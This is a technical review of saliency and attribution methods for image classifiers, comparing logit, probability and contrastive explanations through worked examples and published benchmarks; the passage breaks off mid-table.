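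One example is the original class activation map (CAM), which applies to networks that average each final feature map and feed the averages into a linear layer. A class's heatmap is the sum of the feature maps, weighted by that class's weights in the linear layer. In *Beyond Softmax* (2025), Oh and Noh add the same amount to one feature map's weight for every class. The probabilities stay the same, but every class's heatmap becomes brighter wherever that feature map is active.

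Oh and Noh describe a second distortion, sign collapse. Subtracting a large enough number from every weight makes them all negative without changing any probability, so a heatmap that keeps only positive values goes blank. In the worked classifier, subtracting 6 from every weight turns the cat map into (−2, −5, −1). Sign collapse results from the same shift invariance with a larger shift, so it is better seen as a consequence of the first distortion than as a separate flaw.

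Their remedy is to copy the network's classification head, the layers that turn features into logits, and retrain the copy to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. Each logit passes through its own sigmoid, so adding the same amount to every logit now changes every output. The original head still predicts the class, but the heatmap comes from the retrained copy.

Oh and Noh tested this on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. They multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkens the regions with low heatmap values, and measured the average percentage drop in the class's score. A smaller drop is better. For Grad-CAM on the network ResNet-50, the new head reduced the drop from 46.4% to 19.1% for birds and from 29.5% to 3.7% for cars. In some cases the drop grew, such as from 31.5% to 43.6% for cars with plain CAM on VGG-16.

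They also checked whether the heatmaps located the object in correctly classified ImageNet images. Grad-CAM's success rate rose from 37.0% to 44.7% on VGG-16 but fell by just under one percentage point on both ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

These results are weak evidence that shared shifts had made the original maps worse. A heatmap that is bright everywhere would leave the image unchanged and get the best possible score, a drop of zero, and Oh and Noh report that their maps cover more of the object. Their main text also does not specify which head supplies the score. If it is the new one, the comparison changes the classifier as well as the map. Most importantly, the new heatmap explains a head that did not make the prediction.

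### The case for explaining logits

Logits keep their gradients when the model becomes certain, and they also preserve evidence that cancels out in the probabilities. Logits of (10, 8, 5) and (5, 3, 0) give identical probabilities, but the first set may reflect much more evidence for all three classes. Similarly, feature 2's negative score in the cat probability map would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network detected any signs of a cat.

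The part shared by all the logits may correspond to something visible in the image. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits of a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. People rarely want a map of "cat" to show brightness.

Logits also have the advantage of splitting into sums. Removing feature 1 lowers the cat logit by 4 whether or not feature 2 is present. It lowers the cat probability by 0.631 if feature 2 is present and by 0.603 if it is not, so feature 1 has no single effect on the probability. In networks with a linear final layer, HiResCAM uses this additivity to divide a logit exactly between the object and the background, which is impossible for a probability without a rule for dividing up the interactions.

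### Shared shifts in ordinary training

Lerma and Lucas altered their network by hand and say only that it is "conceivable" for the problem to arise unintentionally. How much the problem matters in practice depends on how large the shifts shared by all logits are in ordinary networks.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that whether training shifts the average of the final layer's weight vectors depends on the training algorithm. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability $p_j$ for each wrong class and $p_j - 1$ for the correct one, and these derivatives sum to zero. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the updates to the weight vectors therefore also sum to zero across classes, so their average doesn't change. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives a general version of this result for training in very small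 steps. Since the starting weights are usually random, their average is usually close to zero, and so is the average logit.

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) compared ordinary Grad-CAM maps with maps of the class's logit minus the average of its rivals' logits, a subtraction that removes any shift shared by all the logits. Across 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four standard networks, the mean squared difference was below 0.001 on maps scaled from 0 to 1. Subtracting only the strongest rival's logit made a much larger difference, between 0.03 and 0.09. They assume that the logit gradients of all classes sum to zero. Softmax does not guarantee this (in the worked classifier the gradients sum to (5, 3, 15)), but the small difference from subtracting the average is what one would expect if it were nearly true of these networks. Scaling the maps from 0 to 1 could still hide a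 shift that strengthened the whole map evenly.

If the average logit hardly varies with the input, a class's logit map is nearly the same as a map of the difference between that class's logit and the average. The map then shows relative evidence, comparing the class with all classes equally instead of mainly with the other likely ones. This supports the use of logit maps, but it also weakens the argument that they show evidence for a class independently of the others.

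Language models are different because developers usually train them with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the updates no longer cancel. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average output vector grew to between 63% and 82% of the typical vector's length. When they used the same step-size scaling for all output vectors, the average stayed at 1% to 3%. Adam causes this drift by taking relatively larger steps for rare words, so the drift may be smaller in classifiers trained on image collections where the classes are about equally common.

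*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) shows that subtracting the average vector after each training step changes no probability but prevents logits from growing so large that rounding errors disrupt training. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) subtracts multiples of the average from the output layers of seven trained language models, also without changing their predictions, although one model needed a correction because it applies a nonlinear function to its logits. Shared shifts therefore arise without anyone adding them deliberately, at least in language models.

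### The difference between two logits

Explaining the difference between two logits combines some advantages of logits and probabilities:

| | Logit | Probability | Difference of two logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by shared shifts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps its gradient when the model is certain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Splits into a sum if the logits do | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps evidence common to all classes | Yes | No | No |
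| Takes every rival into account | No | Yes | No |

The difference between the cat and dog logits, for instance, leaves out "truck". Setpal and Liu prove that recovering the probability of "cat" requires the differences between its logit and those of all the other classes. With 1,000 classes that means 999 maps, so researchers usually pick one rival class or average over several. A plain average gives unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones.

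Explanations of logit differences are harder to manipulate than explanations of a single logit, though not immune. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned the four networks to push their Grad-CAM maps towards the image's edges. On three of them, maps of the class's logit minus the average logit of the other classes changed about a sixth to a half as much as ordinary Grad-CAM maps, measured by mean squared difference. On the fourth, ConvNeXt, the difference maps changed slightly more than the ordinary ones.

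Setpal and Liu suspect that shared shifts also interfere with training a network to keep its attribution map off the background, because the network could change the map without changing its decisions. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, two earlier methods for such training scored 73.8% and 74.8%, no better than ordinary training at 74.8%. Setpal and Liu's method, which uses differences between maps, scored 75.8%. But both earlier methods beat ordinary training when they used finer maps, so shared shifts may not explain why they failed to do so here.

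Explaining a logit difference also requires choosing a second class for comparison. Swapping the two classes only flips the map's sign. The map for "dog rather than cat" is (−3, 1, 0) and the map for "cat rather than dog" is (3, −1, 0), whichever of the two the model predicted.

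## Comparing the map for the predicted class with the map for another class

A common way to study the effect of the class is to make two maps of the same image, one for each of two classes, and measure how similar they are. In the random-logit test, the second class comes from a random draw. Xplique's *Random Logit Metric*, part of an open-source toolkit for explaining neural networks, works as follows:

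1. Make an attribution map for the image's true class.
2. Draw a different class at random.
3. Make a map for that class with the same method and network.
4. Compare the two maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical maps score 1.
5. Repeat for every image and average the scores.

Users of Xplique should read a low average as good only if they expect explanations to be specific to a class.

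Both maps explain a logit, so only the class differs between them. The same procedure works for two probabilities. The test starts from the true class, which differs from the predicted class when the network misclassifies an image. The randomly drawn class may then even be the predicted one. A test of the predicted class should start from that class or use only correctly classified images.

For the worked classifier, cosine similarity is easier to calculate than SSIM. It is 1 for proportional maps and −1 for exact opposites. The cat and dog logit maps, (4, 1, 5) and (1, 2, 5), score 0.87, mainly because feature 3 has the largest value in both.

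### Methods whose maps hardly change

The test goes back to *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020), which studied methods that pass a relevance score backwards through the network, layer by layer, using special rules instead of the ordinary gradient. The paper compared maps for the true class with maps for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs.

The SSIM was very close to 1 for most of these methods, including Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation, PatternAttribution, Guided Backpropagation and common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The only special-rule methods to avoid the problem were DeepLIFT and a basic version of LRP that amounts to input times gradient.

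The reason two classes can get similar maps is easiest to see in Deep Taylor Decomposition, where each unit passes its relevance back only to inputs that contributed positively. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to a different input and the remaining third to the other's main input. Let the two units in the top layer stand for two classes. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the split is 67% to 33% after one step, 56% to 44% after two, and 52% to 48% after three. Starting from the second unit gives 48% to 52% after three steps, so the maps for the two classes are already almost the same.

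Each step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, so contributions never cancel. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class can then change only the scale of the map, and rescaling the heatmap removes that difference. In their simulations with random non-negative matrices, the results were identical to within rounding error after seven steps.

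DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its positive and negative contributions influence each other. In a test without that interaction, it converged too. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason: it discards negative gradients at each layer.

These failures were easy to miss because most photographs in the standard datasets show only one kind of object. Some researchers had noticed the similarity between the maps and tried subtracting a second class's map. Subtracting makes the maps more specific to a class, but Sixt and colleagues found that it does not restore the information from later layers lost in the backward steps.

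### Testing against the runner-up

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients do not have this convergence problem, but their maps for different classes may still be too similar for other reasons. Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (*CASE*, 2025) tested Grad-CAM and four related methods (Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM, AblationCAM and LayerCAM) on four networks, with images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. For comparison, they used the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, instead of a random class.

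For each network and dataset, they sampled 1,000 images and kept those the network classified correctly. They then measured how many of the top 5% of pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

On ImageNet, the five existing methods passed in 10 of the 20 combinations of method and network. Grad-CAM and AblationCAM passed only on DenseNet, while ScoreCAM failed only on VGG. Williamson and colleagues conclude that many popular methods give "nearly identical" maps for different classes, but a failed test shows only a lack of evidence that the median overlap was below half. The threshold is also lenient, since a method with an overlap of 45% could pass, while two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of their choices.

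The DenseNet results depend heavily on the layer. All five methods passed with the last convolutional layer, but only ScoreCAM passed with the final normalisation layer. Williamson and colleagues attribute the better result to the convolutional layer's sparse, selective activity, with fewer than 20 active channels per class. But that layer produces only 32 channels, which DenseNet combines with 1,888 from earlier layers before classifying the image. Maps from the convolutional layer therefore leave out most of the information the classifier receives. Using the normalisation layer, which includes all 1,920 channels, reduces the total from 10 passes to 6.

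Their proposed remedy, also called CASE, is a contrastive version of Grad-CAM. It has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the network's feature maps.
2. Average the gradients of the classes the network most often confuses with it. Three such classes were enough in practice.
3. Remove the part of the first gradient that points in the same direction as this average, then build the heatmap from what remains.

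CASE passed on all four networks and on both DenseNet layers, partly because it is designed to remove what a class shares with the classes it is likely to be confused with, and the test then measures how much they still share.

Removing a shared direction is also different from subtracting one logit from another. In the worked classifier, with "dog" as the only rival, CASE's third step turns the cat gradient into (2.97, −1.07, −0.17), close to the logit difference of (3, −1, 0). Subtracting 4 from every class's weight for feature 1 changes neither the probabilities nor the logit difference, but the CASE result becomes (2.13, −0.42, 1.45), and feature 3 appears to support "cat". CASE therefore reduces the overlap between classes without removing the effect of shared shifts.

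### Competition between classes for each pixel

Another approach is to compare the finished maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduced competition among labels after its input-times-gradient maps gave high scores to many of the same pixels for several classes.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, develop this idea further in a paper for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They argue that explaining logits is a main reason why maps highlight irrelevant regions. Their solution keeps the logit maps but applies softmax to the maps themselves. The paper's first version, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), gives the procedure:

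1. Make a map for each class in a chosen set.
2. At each pixel, apply softmax to the classes' scores, after dividing them by 0.1 to sharpen the differences. This gives each class a share of the pixel.
3. Multiply the class's original score by its share, and set the result to zero unless the share exceeds an equal split by more than 0.01.

Dividing the example classifier's logit maps by 5 puts all their scores between 0 and 1. The shares for "cat" are 0.997 for feature 1, 0.117 for feature 2 and 0.333 for feature 3. Only feature 1's share exceeds one third, so the cat map becomes (0.80, 0, 0). The dog map becomes (0, 0.35, 0). The same features remain when the probability maps are clipped.

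Adding the same amount to a feature's score for every class leaves the shares unchanged, but it can still change the final map because the third step multiplies by the original score.

The main test used 12,500 grids, each made from four ImageNet photographs. For each class, Walter and colleagues measured how much of the positive attribution fell in the correct quarter of the grid. An evenly spread map would score 0.25. On ResNet-50, competition raised the score from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM, from 0.42 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.35 to 0.89 for Guided Backpropagation. The later version covers 18 attribution methods and 7 architectures and reports that scores improved by up to a factor of two on its benchmarks.

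However, the competing classes in the first version's grid test were the four classes present in the grid. The original methods did not have this information, and nobody has it for an ordinary photograph. The score also rose less elsewhere, by an average of 0.12 on a vision transformer and by 0.04 on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects.

In insertion tests scored by probability, competition improved all five methods on ResNet-50 by only 0.01 or 0.02. On the vision transformer, three of the five got worse by 0.03 to 0.06. Walter and colleagues suggest that their maps highlight distinguishing details, such as the handle of a mug, while maps that cover the whole object score higher in insertion tests.

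The grid test also assumes that all the evidence for a class lies in its own photograph. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives a counterexample with two dogs of different breeds, where the features of one dog affected the logit for the other's breed. A map that highlights both dogs may be correct, and a method that removes the second dog from the map would score better by hiding a real influence.

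### Choosing the other class

Similar maps can be correct even outside such grids. In *Peter Parker or Spiderman?*, Mummani, Ketha and Ramaswamy distinguish two reasons why a network might give two classes high scores. The image may contain an object of each class, or the two classes may be alternative predictions for the same object. In the second case, both maps should highlight that object.

Correct logit maps for two classes can be identical after rescaling. Suppose one class's logit has weights (4, 1, 5) and another's has weights (2, 0.5, 2.5). Each input feature affects the second logit half as strongly as the first. Perfect logit maps would fail any test that required the two rescaled maps to look different.

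The meaning of a result depends on how the researcher picks the second class. Most classes drawn uniformly from ImageNet are unrelated to the photograph. If the maps for "Persian cat" and "fire engine" are nearly identical across many images, the method probably ignores the class. Different maps for such unrelated classes are much less informative, because they do not show that the method could separate two similar breeds of cat.

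The runner-up is usually harder to distinguish from the predicted class than a random class is, so different maps are better evidence that the method can pick out distinguishing details. But similar maps are harder to interpret, because the runner-up is often a second guess about the same object. The high similarity that Sixt and colleagues found with random classes is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than the failures against runner-ups in the CASE study. Sixt and colleagues also had a proof that explained the similarity.

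When the other class is drawn uniformly at random, some draws are harder to distinguish from the predicted class than others. More than 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so for a photograph of a dog, more than one draw in ten picks another breed. An average over all draws mixes these similar classes with obviously wrong ones, so reporting the two groups separately would be more informative.

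The predicted class can also be compared with the classes most often confused with it, as in CASE, or with the most similar class, as in *Finer CAM* (2025). For their competition method, Walter and colleagues suggest using the most probable classes together with the least probable one, or comparing only the most and least probable. The last option is easy to automate but is the weakest test of fine distinctions.

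The choice between logit and probability also affects this comparison. An unlikely class's probability map may be mostly the predicted class's map with the signs reversed, so the probability map for a randomly drawn class can look very different from the predicted class's map yet contain little information about the drawn class.

### How signs, scaling and shared shifts affect the result

In the worked classifier, the probability maps for "cat" and "dog" have a cosine similarity of −0.999, or 0.999 after taking the absolute values of both maps. The same two maps can therefore get almost the best or almost the worst score, depending on whether the researcher keeps the signs. For any two-class model, the scores would be exactly −1 and 1, so the test wouldn't measure anything specific to that model.

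SSIM can score opposite patches as nearly identical because it multiplies a term for brightness by a term for contrast and pattern. In a patch where one map is strongly positive and the other is its exact opposite, both terms can be close to −1, which makes their product close to 1. Rescaling the maps to run from 0 to 1 avoids this, but it also moves the zero point that separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

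Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, ran a random-logit test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They reported the absolute value of the average score and left the test out of their ranking of methods. Leaving it out was sensible, because strong positive and negative scores on different images can cancel to an average near zero.

Clipping, which sets negative values to zero, can also make maps look more specific. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the average score over all classes at each location. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the signed cat map can then show the dog as evidence against "cat". Clipping removed the dog and substantially improved the scores for localisation and sparseness, even though the removed information may have been correct.

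Measures that depend on the size of the scores can also be misleading. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measures the distance between the values of maps for two randomly chosen classes. For some images, the two Deep Taylor maps were almost the same. For others, one class had a negative logit and an all-zero map, which made the distance large. The average distance therefore makes Deep Taylor look somewhat sensitive to the class, although it never produced two different, informative maps.

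Logit maps are also vulnerable to shared shifts. The four versions of the worked classifier from the previous section have identical probabilities, but the similarity of their cat and dog logit maps varies widely:

| Added to every logit | Cosine similarity of logit maps | Cosine similarity of probability maps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | −0.999 |
| $-5x_3$ | 0.65 | −0.999 |
| $-4x_1$ | 0.86 | −0.999 |
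| $+20x_2$ | 0.99 | −0.999 |

Logit maps for two classes may be very similar because some evidence raises every logit equally. In that case, the attribution method is working correctly, and the similarity comes from the logits themselves.

### Sensitivity to the class and faithfulness

A method that returned random noise for every class would do very well on the random-logit test, because no two of its maps would be alike. The test can expose a method that ignores the class, but it can't show that the features in a map influenced the model. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) likewise distinguishes such checks from tests of faithfulness to the model's output.

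The CASE study measured both properties. Williamson and colleagues removed the highest-scored pixels and recorded how far the predicted class's probability fell. A larger drop suggests that the pixels mattered more to the prediction. On VGG, the results were:

| Method | Passed the class test | Mean drop in probability |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | No | 0.154 |
| ScoreCAM | No | 0.147 |
| AblationCAM | No | 0.135 |
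| Grad-CAM | No | 0.133 |
| CASE | Yes | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | 0.102 |

All four methods that failed the class test had larger average drops than the two that passed, although the differences between CASE, Grad-CAM and AblationCAM were not statistically significant. (The paper's text lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but its table shows the opposite.) The pattern did not hold across the other networks. On ResNet and DenseNet, no method differed significantly from CASE, and on ConvNeXt, CASE did better than AblationCAM and LayerCAM.

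Williamson and colleagues explain that features shared by several classes can affect the model's confidence more than features unique to one. Removing a whole animal, for example, may reduce the probability of its breed more than removing the markings that distinguish it from similar breeds. A map of the animal and a map of the markings can both be useful, but for answering different questions.

A more direct check is to remove the pixels each map highlights and compare the effects. Walter and colleagues did this for a photograph that their network classified as a zebra with a probability of 1.00. With ordinary Guided Backpropagation, removing the pixels highlighted by either the zebra map or the bison map reduced that probability to 0.00. With competition between the classes, removing the zebra map's pixels reduced it to 0.01, while removing the bison map's pixels left it at 0.97. They show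 only a few such examples, but in this one the difference between the maps corresponds to a difference in what the network used.

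## Experiments where the important features are known

A deletion test can rank two maps of the same photograph, but it cannot show whether either is right, because nobody knows what score a correct map would get. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing a model whose workings they know, or by planting a feature that controls the prediction, and then checking whether the map highlights the important features.

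The classifier in the worked example is a constructed model of this kind. The correct map of its cat logit is (4, 1, 5) from an all-zero baseline, but (4, 1, 0) from a baseline that contains feature 3. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of purpose-built models, also defines its reference answers relative to a baseline input. A known answer is therefore correct only for a particular baseline and explained output.

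Even complete knowledge of the model does not determine the exact attribution scores for a probability. From the all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (0.645, −0.103, 0) for the cat probability, while the Shapley values are (0.617, −0.075, 0). Both maps add up to 0.542. The scores for features 1 and 2 differ because these features interact through softmax, and the two methods divide the interaction differently. Both methods give feature 3 a score of zero because it cannot change any probability. Tests of probability maps are therefore more reliable when they check which features receive attribution than when they compare exact values.

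### Planted triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a network by adding a small pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images and relabelling those images as a target class. The network then classifies clean images normally but predicts the target class when the trigger appears. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used triggers as reference answers, on the reasoning that a good map should highlight the pattern that caused the misclassification. Six methods failed to highlight the whole trigger, and only a model-free approach uncovered all of it.

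We can add a fourth feature to the worked classifier to see how the explained output affects such a test. This feature is a trigger that raises the truck logit by 10 and doesn't change the other two. With the trigger present, the logits are 10 for cat, 8 for dog and 15 for truck, and "truck" has a probability of 0.992. The table shows the truck logit map for three versions of this classifier that differ only by a shift shared by all the logits.

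| Added to every logit | Truck logit map | Share of positive attribution on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 5, 10) | 67% |
| $-5x_3$ | (0, 0, 0, 10) | 100% |
| $+20x_2$ | (0, 20, 5, 10) | 29% |

The gradient of the truck probability is (−0.027, −0.008, 0, 0.075) in all three versions, so all its positive attribution falls on the trigger.

Each logit map correctly describes its own logit. In the first version, feature 3 adds 5 to the truck logit. A trigger test counts that score as an error because the trigger explains the prediction, and feature 3 doesn't help "truck" beat the other classes. Trigger tests therefore favour probabilities and contrastive explanations.

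The advantage also depends on how the test treats negative scores. If the test uses absolute values, those of features 1 and 2 reduce the trigger's share of the probability map from 100% to 68%, almost the same as the 67% for the original logit map.

Having more classes does not necessarily make the two outputs' maps more similar. By Eriksson and colleagues' argument, that happens only if the probability left over from the predicted class is spread over many other classes. A triggered photograph of a cat still contains the cat, and in the worked example "cat" holds 88% of the leftover probability. Adding 1,000 classes with negligible probabilities would hardly change the map. Datasets with more classes usually also have larger images and need different networks, so comparing datasets cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes.

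Detecting backdoors can also involve explaining a class the model did not predict. *NeuronInspect* (2019) detects backdoors using only clean images, on which the network does not normally predict the target class. It makes a gradient map for each candidate class after replacing the softmax layer with a linear one, for the same reason that Simonyan and colleagues maximised logits. That reason is stronger here because the gradient of an unlikely class's probability mostly shows evidence for the predicted class with its sign reversed.

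A gradient can highlight a trigger that is absent from the image, because it measures how the output would change if the trigger's pixels changed. In the worked example, the truck logit's gradient for feature 4 is 10 even when the feature is 0. Input times gradient gives the missing trigger a score of zero, as does Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline. The correct map for a clean image therefore depends on whether it is meant to show the features the network used on that image or the features it would respond to.

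The trigger can be an unreliable reference. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* criticises existing backdoor-based tests as unreliable and proposes triggers that generalise less. If a network has learned to respond to one corner of a trigger, or to anything resembling it, it does not need every pixel of the trigger. A map that highlights only that corner would be correct, but the test would mark it as incomplete. Some of the failures that Lin and colleagues found may therefore reflect what the networks learned.

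### Softmax heads and yes-or-no heads

*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) instead used images constructed so that the important region was known. It used the same kind of grid test as Walter and colleagues, which measures the share of the positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph. Each grid held nine ImageNet photographs rather than four, so an evenly spread map would score 11%.

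They used these grids to compare two ways of training a classifier. They froze networks already trained to turn images into features, then trained a new linear head on top, either with the usual softmax loss or to give a separate yes-or-no answer for each class. The second kind of head is like Oh and Noh's retrained head, except that here the head being explained also makes the prediction.

The table shows the scores for LRP maps on ResNet-50 networks. DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL train a network on unlabelled images, and CLIP trains one on images paired with text.

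| How the frozen network learned | Softmax head | Yes-or-no head |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| Labelled images | 9% | 32% |

The two heads differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point for DINO, MoCov2, BYOL and the network trained on labelled images. Within each row, both maps explain logits and use the same attribution method and frozen features. How the last layer is trained can therefore determine by itself whether a logit map looks specific to its class.

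Gairola and colleagues suspect that softmax's shift invariance is the reason. They made two softmax heads that differ only by a vector added to every class's weights, so they give identical predictions for every image. The LRP maps scored 65.7% for one head and 11.9% for the other. The yes-or-no loss discourages such shifts because it increases when a head raises the logits of absent classes.

The two equivalent heads prove that a shared shift can ruin a localisation score, but not that shifts explain the results in the table, since heads trained with different losses differ in other ways too. A more direct test would be to subtract the average weight vector from each softmax head and check how much of the gap disappears. Large shifts are plausible here because Gairola and colleagues trained the heads with Adam, which can move the average weight vector.

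The scoring rule may also raise the yes-or-no heads' scores. With 1,000 classes, the right answer for any one class is almost always "no", so training tends to turn evidence shared by many classes into evidence against each of them. The grid score ignores negative attribution, so it improves when shared evidence drops below zero, even if the differences between the classes stay the same.

Grad-CAM fits the explanation less well. It did not improve consistently on ordinary networks, even though shared shifts also change its maps and removing the freedom to shift should therefore have helped. Input times gradient did not improve consistently either. Gairola and colleagues attribute these results to noisy gradients in input times gradient and to Grad-CAM's tendency to highlight the background in networks trained without labels. In line with this, both methods improved on the ResNet-50 trained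 with labels, Grad-CAM from 16% to 42% and input times gradient from 10% to 18%.

Rollout can serve as a control because it combines the attention scores inside a vision transformer without using the head, so changing the head of a frozen network should not change Rollout's maps. Its grid score still rose by 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points with the yes-or-no heads, probably because Gairola and colleagues built separate grids for each model from the images it classified most confidently. Differences of a few points may therefore come from the choice of images, but the 40-point gain for DINO is far too large to explain this way.

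Maps may also be unspecific for a reason unrelated to shifts. If two classes share features that a linear head cannot separate, their maps will overlap however the head is trained. Gairola and colleagues replaced the linear yes-or-no head on DINO with three B-cos layers, whose training encourages the weights to align with the inputs. The grid score for Integrated Gradients rose from 70% to 89%, and accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%. Three ordinary layers also raised accuracy but often made localisation worse, so higher accuracy alone does not make the maps more specific.

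They also ran a deletion test in reverse, removing the lowest-scored pixels first and checking whether the prediction stayed stable. On ordinary networks, the yes-or-no heads did consistently better only with LRP, and the other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients and LIME had improved on the grids for the same networks, so better localisation does not guarantee better results on the deletion test.

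### Predicting angles instead of classes

The same problem arises in an exact form when a network predicts an angle. Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, studied networks that output the coordinates of a point, which a fixed decoding step turns into a direction. To predict the time of day, for instance, a network outputs two numbers, and the decoder reads the angle of that point like the hand of a 24-hour clock. The decoder ignores the point's distance from the centre. Zaqy and Bent note that softmax similarly ignores the same amount added to every logit.

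The reference test uses generated images in which the left half encodes the direction and the right half encodes only the distance. Separate branches of the network process the two halves, so the right half cannot affect the predicted direction. The test compares maps built from the gradients of the raw coordinates with maps computed through the decoder.

For directions in three dimensions, raw-coordinate Grad-CAM maps put 72% of their attribution on the irrelevant right half. For angles in a plane, they put about 50% there, no better than chance. Maps computed through the decoder put at least 99.96% on the left half in every version of the task. As with logits, the raw maps correctly explained the raw output, since the right half does change the distance, but not the predicted direction.

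Zaqy and Bent show that computing Integrated Gradients for the raw coordinates and applying the decoder's correction only at the end can still credit an input that affects only the distance. The correction has to be applied at every point along the path, because the direction in which distance grows changes with the predicted angle. For a classifier, correcting at the end is enough, because subtracting one finished logit map from another removes any shared shift.

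Zaqy and Bent also ran tests on real photographs, for which no reference answer exists. One task was to predict the time of day from a picture of a plant. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-scored, and averaged how many hours the predicted time moved around the clock, so a change from 23:50 to 00:10 counts as 20 minutes. A larger average change is better because it suggests the map found pixels the prediction depended on.

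When Grad-CAM was applied to the same network and the same 100 photographs, the result ranged from 1.64 to 2.95 hours depending only on which number was passed backwards. Researchers treat differences of about this size, 1.3 hours, as meaningful when they compare variants of Grad-CAM. The highest score came from one raw coordinate, the cosine. The two lowest, 1.64 and 1.66 hours, came from the decoded angle and an equivalent form of it, the only two choices that ignore the distance.

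The maps that are guaranteed to ignore what the decoder discards therefore came last in the deletion ranking. This does not prove the ranking wrong, because a gradient describes small changes while deletion makes large ones, and a pixel that affects the distance may also affect the angle. About 90% of each photograph was black before the test began, so the result may also depend heavily on how early a map ranks the remaining pixels. In a larger comparison on 767 photographs, Grad-CAM through the decoder beat Grad-CAM on the sum of the raw coordinates for two networks and lost for the other two, with only one trained copy of each network.

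Ignoring the discarded information was also not enough for a good deletion score. In a task that predicted an object's rotation, deletion moved the prediction by 48.9 degrees when the explanation used the sum of the raw coordinates, and by 49.2 degrees when it used a single number computed from the decoded rotation. Combining the gradients for all three directions in which a rotation can change raised this to 63.0 degrees. A single number can miss changes in the prediction even if it ignores everything the decoder discards. The probability of one class has the same limitation because it doesn't show how the remaining probability moves among the other classes.

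### From constructed tasks to ordinary photographs

The synthetic images of Zaqy and Bent exaggerate the problem by keeping relevant and irrelevant information completely apart. When a single network processed both halves of the image, the raw and decoded Grad-CAM maps differed by less than one percentage point in the share of attribution on the relevant half. That network was also deeper and combined its features differently, so Zaqy and Bent ran a more controlled test by gradually mixing features from the left half into the branch that computes the distance. The advantage of decoding, measured with plain gradient maps, shrank from 63 to 40 percentage points. Ordinary networks share most of their features between outputs, so the choice of output probably matters less for them than for the fully separated model.

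Grids have a similar limitation. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the yes-or-no head raised the grid score of CGW1, an attribution method for transformers, by 15.7 percentage points. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the share of positive attribution inside the box around the object rose by only 1.1 points, from 71.0% to 72.1%, and by 1.8 points for objects that filled less than a quarter of the picture. These gains may be smaller partly because a single large object leaves little background where a map could wrongly place attribution, but the grid result would still poorly predict the improvement a user would see.

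A planted trigger is easier to find than most real evidence because it is compact and can determine the prediction alone. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, the ears, fur and background may each be enough for the network to predict the breed, and many of the same features also support other breeds. Finding a trigger that the network demonstrably uses is therefore an easy test, and a method that passes it may still divide the credit badly among overlapping features, where logit and probability maps can differ most. Trigger experiments also test only whether a map shows why the predicted class won, and some users want to know something else.

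## Deletion tests on the predicted class and on other classes

Ordinary photographs contain no planted trigger, so researchers usually use a deletion test to compare maps of these images. If the test measures a different output from the one a map explains, the map can score badly even if it describes the explained output perfectly.

### How the scored output can decide the winner

In the worked classifier, the cat logit map, (4, 1, 5), gives the removal order 3, 1, 2, and the cat probability map, (0.332, −0.099, 0), gives 1, 3, 2. The table shows the results of both orders under both scores. The areas use the trapezoidal rule, which also counts the value before any removal. For a given output, this adds the same amount to every order's plain average, so it cannot change the ranking.

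| Order of removal | Cat logit | Area | Cat probability | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (logit map) | 10, 5, 1, 0 | 3.67 | 0.876, 0.876, 0.245, 0.333 | 0.575 |
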